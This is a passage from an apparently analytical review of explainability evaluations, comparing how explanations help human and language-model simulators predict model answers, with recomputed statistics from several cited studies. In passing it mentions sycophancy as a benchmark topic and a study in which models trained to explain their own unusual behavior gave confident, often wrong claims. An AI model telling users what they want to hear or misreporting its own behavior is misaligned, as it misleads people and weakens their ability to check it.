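This result could mean that the explanations were useless, or that GPT-4 could not use them. To find out which, Mills and colleagues replaced the target model with a formula that scores each of the five variable phrases, multiplies each score by a weight, and converts the sum into a probability. Because they knew exactly how this synthetic model worked, they could write explanations that were certain to be informative. A vague version named the phrases that push the answer furthest toward yes or no and ranked the five positions by importance. A full version gave the weights and the scores of all the phrases in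 the training questions.

| Prediction method | Mean divergence from the synthetic model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without an explanation | 0.54 |
| Always predicting the average training answer | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 with the vague explanation | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 with the full weights | 0.16 |

This check clearly shows that GPT-4 can use a large, explicit hint, but it leaves open whether GPT-4 would benefit from a small one. The explanations of the synthetic model state a rule for the whole model, while each explanation in the main benchmark concerns a single answer. GPT-4 also had far more room to improve on the synthetic model. Without an explanation, it did worse there than a constant guess, whereas its divergence from the real target models was already about 0.10.

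GPT-4 made mistakes even with the full formula. In a sample of its reasoning printed by Mills and colleagues, it converts a sum of −1.24 into a probability of 0.775 instead of 0.22. Some of the remaining divergence may come from such mistakes rather than from missing information. People did not take this test, so nobody knows whether they would have gained as much from the weights.

### People on the same questions

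For the human comparison, Mills and colleagues hired ten college-educated labellers for 40 hours each, at a total cost of $3,200. The labellers worked through 1,848 prompts based on 375 questions from five topics, with Flan-Alpaca as the target model. They saw the same ten examples as GPT-4 and typed a probability. The researchers instructed them to predict the language model's answer rather than give their own. Each labeller first had to pass three very easy questions in which the explanations made the pattern obvious.

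Across the five topics combined, no explanation method clearly beat the no-explanation control for human or model readers. Each method's 95% confidence interval overlapped the control's. Mills and colleagues count this as evidence in favor of their benchmark.

The verdicts differed on individual topics. On hiring decisions, rationales and salience explanations helped people predict the model's behavior, while GPT-4 predicted it equally well with and without them. GPT-4 predicted better than people on almost every topic and with almost every type of explanation.

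These two differences are probably connected. On the full set of hiring questions, GPT-4's divergence from Flan-Alpaca without explanations was only 0.02, the lowest of all 12 topics, so an explanation could hardly have improved on it. People had more room to improve because their predictions without explanations were worse.

### Does the automated test miss benefits or invent them?

GPT-4 outperformed people, so Mills and colleagues infer that their benchmark is more likely to miss a benefit than to report one that people would not get. A strong simulator may work out from the ten examples what a person would need an explanation to see. Hiring decisions fit this account, as does a test on three topics with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker simulator. Rationales reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean divergence from Vicuna from 0.15 to 0.12, but GPT-4's only from 0.09 to 0.08. However, another type of explanation,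 a similar question with a different answer, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's divergence from 0.15 to 0.18.

The inference covers only one source of error. A strong simulator may also gain from information that people cannot use. The full weights of the synthetic model might be an example, because using them requires adding up weighted scores and converting the sum into a probability. GPT-4's divergence fell by 0.38 with this explanation, but a person without a calculator might have gained much less.

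The human study had little chance of detecting a benefit that appears for GPT-4 but not for people, because no method clearly helped GPT-4 on the questions that people answered. Mills and colleagues report GPT-4's most notable success on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Similar questions with different answers reduced its divergence from 0.19 to 0.15, but the human labellers did not work on that topic. In another setting, Hong and Roth's study of self-explanations found larger gains for model readers than for people, so the model results overstated the benefit to people. Inferring from GPT-4's results whether explanations help people is reasonable for ALMANACS, where GPT-4 already predicts well without help, but it isn't a general rule for model simulators.

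### How much can a shared null result validate?

If a model simulator ignored every explanation, its predictions would show no benefit from any of them. If people also found no benefit, the two results would match, even though the model had not tested whether the explanations help.

Some invented numbers show why a match between simulator and human results is more informative when people find a clear benefit from explanations than when they find none. Suppose a simulator either responds to explanations as people do or ignores them completely. When people find no benefit, the responsive simulator also shows none 90% of the time and the other shows none 95% of the time, so a match barely helps us tell which kind we have. When people find a clear benefit, the responsive simulator also shows one 80% of the time, but the other shows one only 5% of the time, by chance. A match is then 16 times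 as likely if the simulator is responsive.

The test with the synthetic model shows that GPT-4 can use at least some explanations, but not that it used the ones in the main benchmark. Mills and colleagues print three samples of its reasoning about a real target model, each with a different type of explanation. In all three, GPT-4 looks for patterns in the earlier answers and never mentions the explanations. The explanations may also have been too poor to help any reader. One salience list consists largely of fragments such as "would", "choose" and a question mark, and Mills and colleagues could not see how it would help anyone predict the target model's other answers.

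The human result is also uncertain. With about 74 predictions per topic and condition, a modest benefit would be easy to miss, especially when the test is whether confidence intervals overlap. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, the 95% intervals separate only when the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, whereas the difference is significant in a conventional test at 2.8. Explanations may have helped both people and GPT-4 by amounts too small to detect, and those amounts may have differed.

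Human studies often find no benefit from explanations. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit the inputs during training and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. They still predicted new outputs only slightly better than by guessing, and explanations did not improve their accuracy, even for simple linear models. If most explanations fail to help people, a simulator that always predicts no benefit will usually be right. A comparison is therefore more informative if it includes some explanations that have been shown to help people.

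In some settings, certain explanations help model simulators much more than others. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how Llama 3 would answer questions about a passage. Showing it Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact matches by 24 percentage points, and naming the most influential sentence raised it by 17. Naming the most influential words made almost no difference. A second simulator, DeepSeek-R1, also gained most from the step-by-step reasoning, and sentences were again the most useful unit to name, although the two simulators did not always make the same predictions. Like ConSim's rankings, these results show agreement only between models. An older kind of simulator has been compared with people on explanations that clearly differed in how much they helped.

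### Trained agents that picked the same winners

Before researchers used language models as readers, Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained small neural networks for this role (*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, 2022). These networks, which they call agents, receive the same information as a human participant, in numerical form. The researchers train each agent on examples with the correct answers, then test it on new ones. The agent's test accuracy measures how much usable information the explanation contains.

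The paper compares agents with people on three tasks:

- **Predicting an output.** The reader predicts a classifier's decision about a person's income. The human results come from Hase and Bansal's study.
- **Judging the effect of a change.** The reader sees a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and says whether making it longer would raise that price.
- **Finding a data error.** The reader looks for signs that a model's training data contained a particular error, in which an average had replaced missing ages.

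For each of the last two tasks, Chen, Johnson and colleagues recruited 80 online workers and assigned 20 to each condition. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP, Anchors and a GAM. LIME and SHAP score each feature's importance for a single decision. Anchors states conditions under which the decision would stay the same. A GAM is a model built so that people can read each feature's contribution directly.

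| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an output | LIME | 94% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 89% | 76% |
| | none | 82% | 71% |
| Judging the effect of a change | LIME | 95% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 53% | 41% |
| | GAM | 54% | 46% |
| | none | 56% | 49% |
| Finding a data error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | none | 67% | 41% |

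For the first two tasks, the table gives the accuracy of agents that had practiced on 16 examples, about as many as the people had. For the third, it gives their accuracy when each question included explanations for 1,000 data points, the number used in the human study.

On each of the three tasks, the same explanation method worked best for agents and people. LIME was the best method on two tasks and the worst on the third, so an agent that always favored LIME would not have matched people on all three, and neither would one that ignored the explanations. This agreement is much stronger evidence than a shared null result, although each task compared only two or three explanation methods.

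Agents and people disagreed about the size of the benefit and about some smaller differences. Agents were far more accurate than people, and Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict people's. On the first task, Anchors raised the agent's accuracy by 7 points and people's by 5, but the human gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.234, compared with 0.014 for LIME). Anchors might not help people, or Hase and Bansal's 32 students might have been too few to detect a benefit.

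An average can also hide large differences between people. On the furniture task, the accuracy of workers who saw LIME had a standard deviation of 28 points, about twice that of the other groups. If eight of the 20 workers had answered perfectly and the other twelve had guessed, the average would have been 70% and the standard deviation about 26 points, close to the real figures. Chen, Johnson and colleagues also believe that many workers, but not all, learned how to use LIME. The agent's score of 95% shows that LIME's explanations contained useful information, but it doesn't show how many people would find it.

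Workers who saw SHAP scores on the furniture task were right only 41% of the time, and the confidence interval of 35% to 48% lies below the 50% expected from guessing. The scores may have misled some of them. In a pilot with longer instructions, many participants wrongly assumed that a positive importance score for length meant that a longer item would cost more. The difference from the group without explanations was not statistically significant, so the result only hints at a weakness of the method. An agent that trains on correct answers learns to disregard a misleading cue that people may go on trusting.

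The verdict can also depend on the agent. Chen, Johnson and colleagues repeated the furniture task with a different learning algorithm. After 16 practice examples, this agent scored 48% in every condition, which would have led them to conclude that no explanation helped. After 64 examples, its accuracy with LIME was nearly 100%, and the verdict from its results matched the human verdict again.

An earlier paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), also trained models as simulators, but gave them explanations only during training. According to Chen, Johnson and colleagues, its automated results differed significantly from those of its human study. They stress that its automated test was not designed to copy the human procedure, whereas they designed their agents to receive what the participants saw.

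### The same agents and professional fraud analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the method to an earlier study in which professional analysts decided whether online purchases were fraudulent. The analysts saw the details of each purchase and a machine-learning model's fraud score, with or without an explanation of the score, and the agents received the same information. Because the analysts judged the purchases rather than predicting the model's behavior, the study tests whether explanations improve decisions. The measure was the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions.

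| Information beyond the purchase details | Revenue lost by the agent | Revenue lost by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score only | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and LIME explanation | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Martin and colleagues conclude that the results for agents and analysts agree, because the confidence intervals overlap in both groups and no explanation beat the fraud score alone. But the agents' estimated revenue loss was lower with TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP than with the score alone, while the analysts' was slightly higher with every explanation. These differences may be due to chance. If they are real, a larger study would have found that the explanations helped the agents and hurt the analysts.

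The agents' agreement with analysts on single purchases was modest. When Martin and colleagues compared a purchase that an analyst had called fraudulent with one that an analyst had not, the agent rated the first as more suspicious 68% to 73% of the time, depending on the explanation. Chance would give 50%. The original fraud score, which the analysts could already see, did about as well, at 70% to 73%.

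### A psychology experiment with language models as participants

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) reran a human experiment with seven language models in place of the participants. The original was the first experiment in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023). In that experiment, 177 participants learned about an app that judges either whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving (a familiar subject) or whether a chemical is safe to handle (an unfamiliar one).

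Each participant first saw 16 of the app's decisions with explanations and rated how helpful the explanations were. Some received causal explanations, for example that a man was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. Others received counterfactual ones, for example that he would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. All participants then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases, without explanations, and rated their confidence.

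Celar and Byrne tested whether each of the three measures depended on the type of explanation, the familiarity of the subject, or a particular combination of the two.

| Measure | Type of explanation | Familiarity | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated helpfulness | higher for counterfactual | higher for alcohol | no effect |
| Prediction accuracy | no effect | higher for alcohol (66% against 56%) | no effect |
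| Confidence | no effect | higher for alcohol | no effect |

The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, reproduced six of the nine results. Qwen 2 72B matched all three results on prediction accuracy. Like people, it predicted better in the familiar domain, and the type of explanation didn't affect its accuracy. It missed three of the six results on helpfulness and confidence. Every model matched people least well on confidence. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest that language models have difficulty expressing how certain they are.

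Agreement on six of the nine results is less impressive than it sounds, because five of the human results were null, and simulated participants that showed no effects at all would have matched people on the significance of those five. On prediction accuracy, the only positive result that the models and the people shared concerned the familiarity of the subject. Neither group showed a significant difference between the two types of explanation in how well they helped prediction. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either type helped at all.

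Agreeing with people on a statistical test is also different from giving similar responses. Qwen 2 72B's average helpfulness ratings were fairly close to people's, especially for the alcohol app. Its accuracy was further from theirs, particularly for the chemical app, and its confidence ratings were the furthest. Whether a difference is significant depends partly on how much participants vary, and runs of one model may not vary as people do.

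Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also found that the setup affected the verdicts. Models given a memory of earlier cases tended to match people better than models without one, though less consistently. Averaging several runs for each simulated participant increased the number of matches in 11 of 14 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other three. Larger models were not always better. Llama 3 8B matched more of the human results than Llama 3 70B, while Qwen 2 72B clearly outperformed Qwen 2 7B. The researchers could identify the best model and setup only because they already had the human results. The original study was public, so its results could also have been in the models' training data.

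## Do explanations help model readers as much as human readers?

Hong and Roth's study of self-explanations gave people and language models the same kind of test, with and without explanations. The explanations raised people's simulation accuracy by 2 percentage points and the models' by 15 to 30. Much of that difference comes from the scoring. People had to make a prediction every time, but the models could decline, which counted as a wrong answer. If GPT-4.1, the stronger of the two models, had also been forced to guess, its gain might have been between 2 and 7 points. There is too little human data to rule out either figure for people.

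### The same test for people and models

The questions came from StrategyQA, and the target models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Hong and Roth paired each original question with seven counterfactuals. Three came from language models, which wrote follow-up questions freely. The other four came from fixed kinds of edit:

- **Presupposition flip** changes a condition behind the answer. "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about a president in a France without a king.
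- **Contextualization** adds one or two relevant facts to the question.
- **Lexical substitution** replaces the key term with a related one.
- **Scalar adjustment** makes a word such as "all" weaker or stronger, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"

The model simulators were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1. The human simulators were 28 university students who volunteered, most of them frequent users of language models. They worked on 50 of the original questions, with GPT-4 as the target model. In the first round they saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the counterfactual. In the second they also saw GPT-4's explanation. In both rounds they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted yes or no, and wrote a sentence or two explaining their decision.

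| Counterfactual | People's accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Contextualization | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

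Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38.

### Is the human gain real?

Fifty questions with seven counterfactuals each make 350 predictions per round, so a gain of 2 points is about seven more correct predictions. If the two rounds were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 350) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to +9 points. Hong and Roth give the number of questions as 100 for each type of counterfactual, which probably counts both rounds. Even with 100 in each round, the standard error would be 2.6 points, still larger than the gain.

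The instructions indicate that the same people saw the same questions again, so the rounds were not independent. This makes the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on how many predictions changed. If people changed 21 predictions from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, for example, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about three times in ten. The gain would be statistically clear only if almost nobody had switched from right to wrong, and the participants' written reasons show that some did. The gains for single types of counterfactual are even weaker evidence, since the largest, for contextualization, is three predictions out of 50.

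Some of the rise in accuracy or confidence could also come from practice. Everyone saw the explanation on a second look at the question, and no group took a second look without one.

### Why the model gains are so much larger

Explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's simulation accuracy by 30 to 32 points and GPT-4.1's by 15 to 16, averaged over the three target models and all seven types of counterfactual. These gains are well outside the confidence interval for human readers, but the human and model readers followed different rules.

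Hong and Roth let the models decline, as Chen and colleagues had done, but counted each refusal as an error, so a model's simulation accuracy is the product of two quantities:

simulation accuracy = guess rate × simulation precision

The guess rate is the share of counterfactuals on which the model makes a prediction. An explanation can raise the score by improving the model's predictions, or just by getting it to predict more often.

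On counterfactuals written by GPT-4, reading GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1's simulation accuracy from 66.0% to 80.9%, a gain of 14.9 points. Without the reasoning, GPT-4.1 guessed on 76.8% of the questions, and 86.0% of its guesses were right (its precision). With the reasoning, it guessed on 91.9%, with a precision of 88.1%. Multiplying the rise in guess rate by the average precision gives 0.151 × 0.871 = 0.131, so about 13 of the 15 points come from guessing more often. Precision rose by only 2.1 points, close to the gain for human readers.

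The other types of counterfactual follow the same pattern.

| Counterfactual | Guess rate | Precision | Gain in accuracy (points) | Part due to more guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 59.1% → 79.9% | 82.6% → 86.8% | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 76.8% → 91.9% | 86.0% → 88.1% | 14.9 | 13.1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 70.7% → 89.6% | 85.1% → 87.3% | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Presupposition flip | 63.8% → 88.0% | 83.1% → 81.4% | 18.6 | 19.9 |
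| Contextualization | 96.3% → 96.7% | 85.3% → 86.0% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Lexical substitution | 42.5% → 56.9% | 81.9% → 85.9% | 15.1 | 12.1 |
| Scalar adjustment | 39.2% → 66.1% | 83.9% → 85.3% | 23.4 | 22.8 |

On average, precision rose by 1.8 points. The contextualization questions are a natural check because GPT-4.1 almost never declined them, even without an explanation, so its situation was nearly the same as that of the human readers. Its gain on these questions shrank to 1 point. With GPT-4's post-hoc explanations (justifications written after the answer), the gain on these questions was 1.8 points.

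The explanations may have helped GPT-4.1 more than its precision scores show. Precision covers different questions in the two rounds, and the questions that the model declined at first may have been harder. When GPT-4 wrote the counterfactuals, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 made a guess rose by 15.1 points between rounds, and the share it answered correctly rose by 14.9 points. Either nearly all the new guesses were right, or the model also corrected some earlier ones. The published scores don't show how GPT-4.1 would have done on the declined questions if it had been forced to guess.

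Two assumptions give a rough range. If its forced guesses had been as accurate as its other predictions, the gain in that row would be 2.1 points, the same as the rise in precision. If they had been coin flips, its accuracy would have risen from 77.6% to 85.0%, a gain of 7.4 points. Over all seven rows, the coin-flip assumption gives an average gain of 7.3 points, which is less than half the published 15.9 and within the confidence interval for people. The same correction reduces GPT-3.5 Turbo's average gain from 30 points to 13, which is still above that interval. People scored 36% on presupposition flips, so forced guesses can also be less accurate than coin flips, in which case the model's true gain would be larger.

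These calculations use only the rows for GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. The published figures in those rows are consistent to within about a point, except in two of GPT-3.5 Turbo's rows. Some of the other rows contain errors. For example, with post-hoc explanations and lexical substitution, GPT-4.1 supposedly predicted 56.1% of the answers correctly but made predictions for only 52.8%.

Conversely, people could be scored as Hong and Roth scored the models. Suppose people had very low confidence in 30% of their predictions in the first round and 5% in the second, and all of these counted as refusals. If accuracy on the rest matched the overall human figures, the score would rise from 0.70 × 0.614 = 0.43 to 0.95 × 0.634 = 0.60. The gain would be 17 points instead of 2 because of the rise in confidence. The participants' confidence ratings would allow this calculation with real numbers, but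 Hong and Roth report only the averages.

### Do weaker readers gain more?

Hong and Roth say explanations help GPT-4.1 less than their other simulator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, because GPT-4.1 already predicts well without them. For GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo's larger gain seems to come more from having guessed less often without explanations than from having predicted less accurately. Without explanations, both simulators had an average precision of about 84%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed on 52% of the questions, compared with 64% for GPT-4.1.

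Headroom does matter in other studies. On hiring questions in ALMANACS, explanations helped people but not GPT-4, which already predicted almost perfectly. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compared 14 models with the participants in published human studies. In one of those studies, people classified short biographies with the help of an AI system's advice and explanations. The models did so well without any help that explanations could add little, and Kenny and colleagues moved the results to an appendix and left them out of their average agreement with the human studies. Including them would make the average more informative, because a developer might meet the same problem without having human results to reveal it.

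Kenny and colleagues also give a simple account of why gains differ. They write a model's average score in each condition as the human average plus an error. Subtracting the control condition gives

model's gain = human gain + (error with explanation − error without explanation)

If a model reader's errors are equal with and without the explanation, they cancel and its gain matches the human gain, even if the model is much better overall. A model that often declines to answer without an explanation has a large negative error in that condition only, so its gain is too high. A model that scores near the maximum without an explanation has a large positive error in that condition, so its gain is too low. Two explanation methods can still rank in the same order as they do for human readers if their errors differ by less than their human scores do, which is why Kenny and colleagues compare rankings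 and don't expect effect sizes to match.

Explanations may even make a stronger reader less accurate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own unusual behavior and tested the explanations on five model simulators, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The trained explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. They hurt the strong simulators but helped the weak ones, which had few good predictions to lose. The study had no human simulators, so it doesn't show which group people would have resembled.

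### Do they agree on the same questions?

Hong and Roth report that, on questions answered by both humans and the model, predictions from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker simulator, matched the human ones an average of 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. For GPT-4.1, the average was 56.6% both with and without explanations.

| Counterfactual | GPT-3.5 Turbo and people, without → with explanation | GPT-4.1 and people, without → with explanation | Target model repeats its first answer |
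|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 53% → 54% | 56% → 60% | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 47% → 44% | 44% → 54% | 48% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 61% → 56% | 64% → 74% | 48% |
| Presupposition flip | 35% → 30% | 34% → 60% | 47% |
| Contextualization | 78% → 82% | 66% → 48% | 65% |
| Lexical substitution | 74% → 74% | 60% → 48% | 60% |
| Scalar adjustment | 74% → 74% | 72% → 52% | 60% |

GPT-4.1's average did not change because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Explanations brought it closer to people on presupposition flips and on questions written by language models, but took it further from them on the other three types. Each figure is based on about 50 predictions, so differences of 10 points could easily be chance. The 26-point rise on presupposition flips is less likely to be chance.

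Hong and Roth don't explain how refusals entered these figures. Refusals can't in general have counted as disagreements, because GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed on less than half of the lexical substitution questions without an explanation, yet agreed with people on 74%. They also don't seem to have been left out, because the percentages for every type fit totals of 49 or 50 questions. Most likely, the models' output included a yes or no for nearly every question, even those they judged unpredictable. If so, these answers could also supply the missing forced-guess gains.

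An agreement of 59% is no more than two readers would reach if their errors were independent. If a person is right on 63% of the questions and a model on 85%, roughly the precision in this study, two such readers would both be right or both be wrong on 0.63 × 0.85 + 0.37 × 0.15 = 0.59 of the questions. The overall figures are therefore no evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo was misled on the same questions as people.

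GPT-4.1's rate of agreement with people is hard to reconcile with its reported accuracy. With explanations, people were right on 82% of the contextualized questions and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 48%. On a yes/no question, GPT-4.1 can be right only if it agrees with a correct person or disagrees with an incorrect one, so its accuracy on these questions was at most 48% + 18% = 66%. On the full set of contextualized questions, it was right more than 80% of the time. Either the 50 questions used to compare it with people were unusually hard for GPT-4.1, or Hong and Roth calculated the two sets of figures differently.

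### Copying the first answer

A simulator can make a prediction without any insight by repeating the target model's answer to the original question. Hong and Roth call this anchoring. The last column of the table shows how often a reader who always did this would be right, which is about 54% of the time on average, but 60% or more on contextualization, lexical substitution and scalar adjustment.

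People did best on those three types, with 76% to 82% correct before they saw any explanation. Many wrote that the model would give the same answer because the follow-up question was so similar to the original. The guidelines had suggested this reasoning as a typical pattern, along with expecting the opposite answer when a condition is reversed, so readers without such guidance may use it less often. Where the target model often changed its answer, people did little better than chance, or worse. Much of the variation in human accuracy may therefore reflect how often the model repeats its original answer.

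Model simulators usually copied less when they had an explanation. With GPT-4's explanations, GPT-4.1's rate of copying fell by 2 to 10 points in all 14 combinations of explanation type and counterfactual type, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell in 12 of the 14. The drop was often much larger when the target model's first answer had been wrong, reaching 30 points for some of the questions written by language models. But with post-hoc explanations by Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 copied wrong answers slightly more often on five of the seven counterfactual types.

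Hong and Roth treat less copying of wrong answers as a correction. For a simulator, whether it is one depends on what the target model does next. If the target model repeats its mistake, a simulator that doesn't copy the mistake will give the correct answer but predict the model's behavior wrongly. We can't tell from copying rates alone whether a simulator has learned where the target model will change its answer or has drifted toward the correct answers.

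### How people used the explanations

The average gain was small, but the participants' written reasons show that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned programs that provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students. A participant concluded that few students are guaranteed a lunch and used this to predict the answer to the follow-up question.

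In other cases the explanation only confirmed what the reader already expected, which makes a reader more confident but not more accurate. For example, an explanation about the National Zoo in Washington added that the zoo doesn't currently house harbor seals, which supported a prediction the participant had already made correctly.

Some explanations did not address what the follow-up question changed. In one case, GPT-4 had argued that buying a Boeing 737-800 was possible "if all conditions align", and the follow-up question changed the conditions. The participant wrote that it was unclear whether the model would still give the same answer. A model simulator could decline to answer, but the participant had to choose yes or no.

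Explanations also misled people. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a reader can drop a correct first prediction because of a plausible detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer. They chose their examples to illustrate patterns and don't report how common each pattern was. They also didn't analyze the model simulators' reasoning in the same way, so their study doesn't show whether the same details mislead models, which matters if models are to replace people in finding misleading explanations.

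### Confidence without accuracy

Explanations made both human and model readers more confident. People's confidence rose by more than a point on a five-point scale, but their predictions improved only slightly, if at all. When given GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 made a prediction in 81% of cases on average, up from 64%, and its number of correct predictions rose by almost as much.

Other studies have found a similar gap when people use explanations to solve problems or check an AI system's answers, rather than to predict its behavior. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and finally saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer. After they saw the explanation, it was 48.8%, but their confidence rose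 from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more confident and more likely to adopt the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

The gap is not inevitable. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI system's answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw explanations by a language model got 72.5% right. The group with explanations followed correct answers more often and rejected more of the wrong ones. Verbal arguments may be easier to check than descriptions of a visual pattern.

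Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge an AI system's answers to difficult science and math problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The percentages below of wrong answers accepted are calculated from the paper's acceptance and error rates.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
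|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 54% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 76% | 54% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures only partly support this, since people who saw the model's reasoning accepted more correct answers but no more wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, the smaller differences are uncertain. In this sample, only two-sided arguments clearly led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

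An explanation that makes people much more certain of their predictions without changing those predictions may do harm, because people will be less likely to check them. Studies can't detect this effect from a model simulator's accuracy, so they need confidence ratings from people.

### When the explanation supplies missing information

Hong and Roth's later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, reports larger gains for some explanations, but it had no human readers. Its questions come from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about short passages, some of which can't be answered from the passage. The target model either gives a short answer or replies "NA". GPT-5-mini then predicts the target model's reply to another question about the same passage. A prediction of "NA" now counts as correct when the target model also replies "NA", which removes one problem with the earlier design.

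According to the formal description of the test, the simulator sees the passage, but the prompts that Hong and Roth print contain only the two questions, the target model's first answer and, in the second round, the explanation. In one example, the simulator has to predict the target model's answer to a question about when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. Without an explanation, it predicts 1890. After seeing the target model's reasoning, which notes that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly switches to "NA".

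The explanation helped here by reporting what was in the passage, which a person who had the passage would already know. The prompt also instructs the simulator to return "NA" if the question is unanswerable. A simulator that hasn't seen the passage may therefore return "NA" because it lacks the information, and still get credit if the target model abstained.

Several results suggest that much of the gain comes from information about the task. GPT-5-mini gained an average of 21.5 points from reading the target model's step-by-step reasoning, and 19.6 points from reading a different model's reasoning about the same question. Mistral's reasoning helped more in predicting Qwen's answers than in predicting Mistral's own. Randomly chosen sentences from the passage raised accuracy in predicting Llama 3's answers by 4.5 points, although the sentence that had most influenced its answer raised it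 by 17. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

The reasoning changed 332 of the 1,204 predictions for Llama 3 from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong. The other 829 stayed right or stayed wrong.

The benefit also depended on how the reader used the explanation. Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate each target model, with or without its explanations, and tested it on new questions with no explanations shown. Training on step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 15 points for Llama 3 but by only 3 for Mistral. Training on the influential sentences, which had helped GPT-5-mini so much, made almost no difference. People might resemble either kind of reader, or neither. Hong and Roth leave open how closely their model-based scores match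 human understanding. A direct test would have to give people and models the same passage, ask both for a prediction, and compare their gains.

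## Can an explanation give a model the answer without explaining anything?

An explanation that states the target model's answer helps any simulator predict that answer, even if it gives no reasons. Researchers call this label leakage. It badly distorted early automated tests, which asked the simulator to predict the answer to the same question the explanation was about. Testing on counterfactuals removes the most obvious leaks but not all. An explanation can also contain information that a language model can use but a person can't, and there is little direct evidence on how often this happens.

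### How an answer leaks

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares four explanations for the answer "yes" to the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse.

| Explanation | Content | Gives reasons | States the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Chuck Norris is a person, and people can ride horses | yes | no |
| Reasons and answer | the same reasons, then "The answer is True" | yes | yes |
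| Restatement | Chuck Norris could ride a horse | no | yes |
| Answer only | "The answer is True" | no | yes |

Suppose a simulator predicts the target model's answers correctly 70% of the time without explanations. Explanations that only state the answer raise this to 100%, an explanation gain of 0.30, which is the largest possible. If explanations that give real reasons raise it to 90%, their gain is only 0.20, so they score lower than the ones that explain nothing.

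Discarding every explanation that gives away the answer would not solve the problem, because good arguments usually lead to their conclusion. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues were the first to use a model to control for leakage in written explanations. Their datasets were CommonsenseQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and SNLI. The simulator was T5-Base, a small language model that they trained for the purpose. The score takes five steps:

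1. Train the simulator to predict the target model's answers from the question and the explanation. Hide one or the other at random, so that the simulator learns to use both.
2. For each test question, collect three predictions: one from the question alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both.
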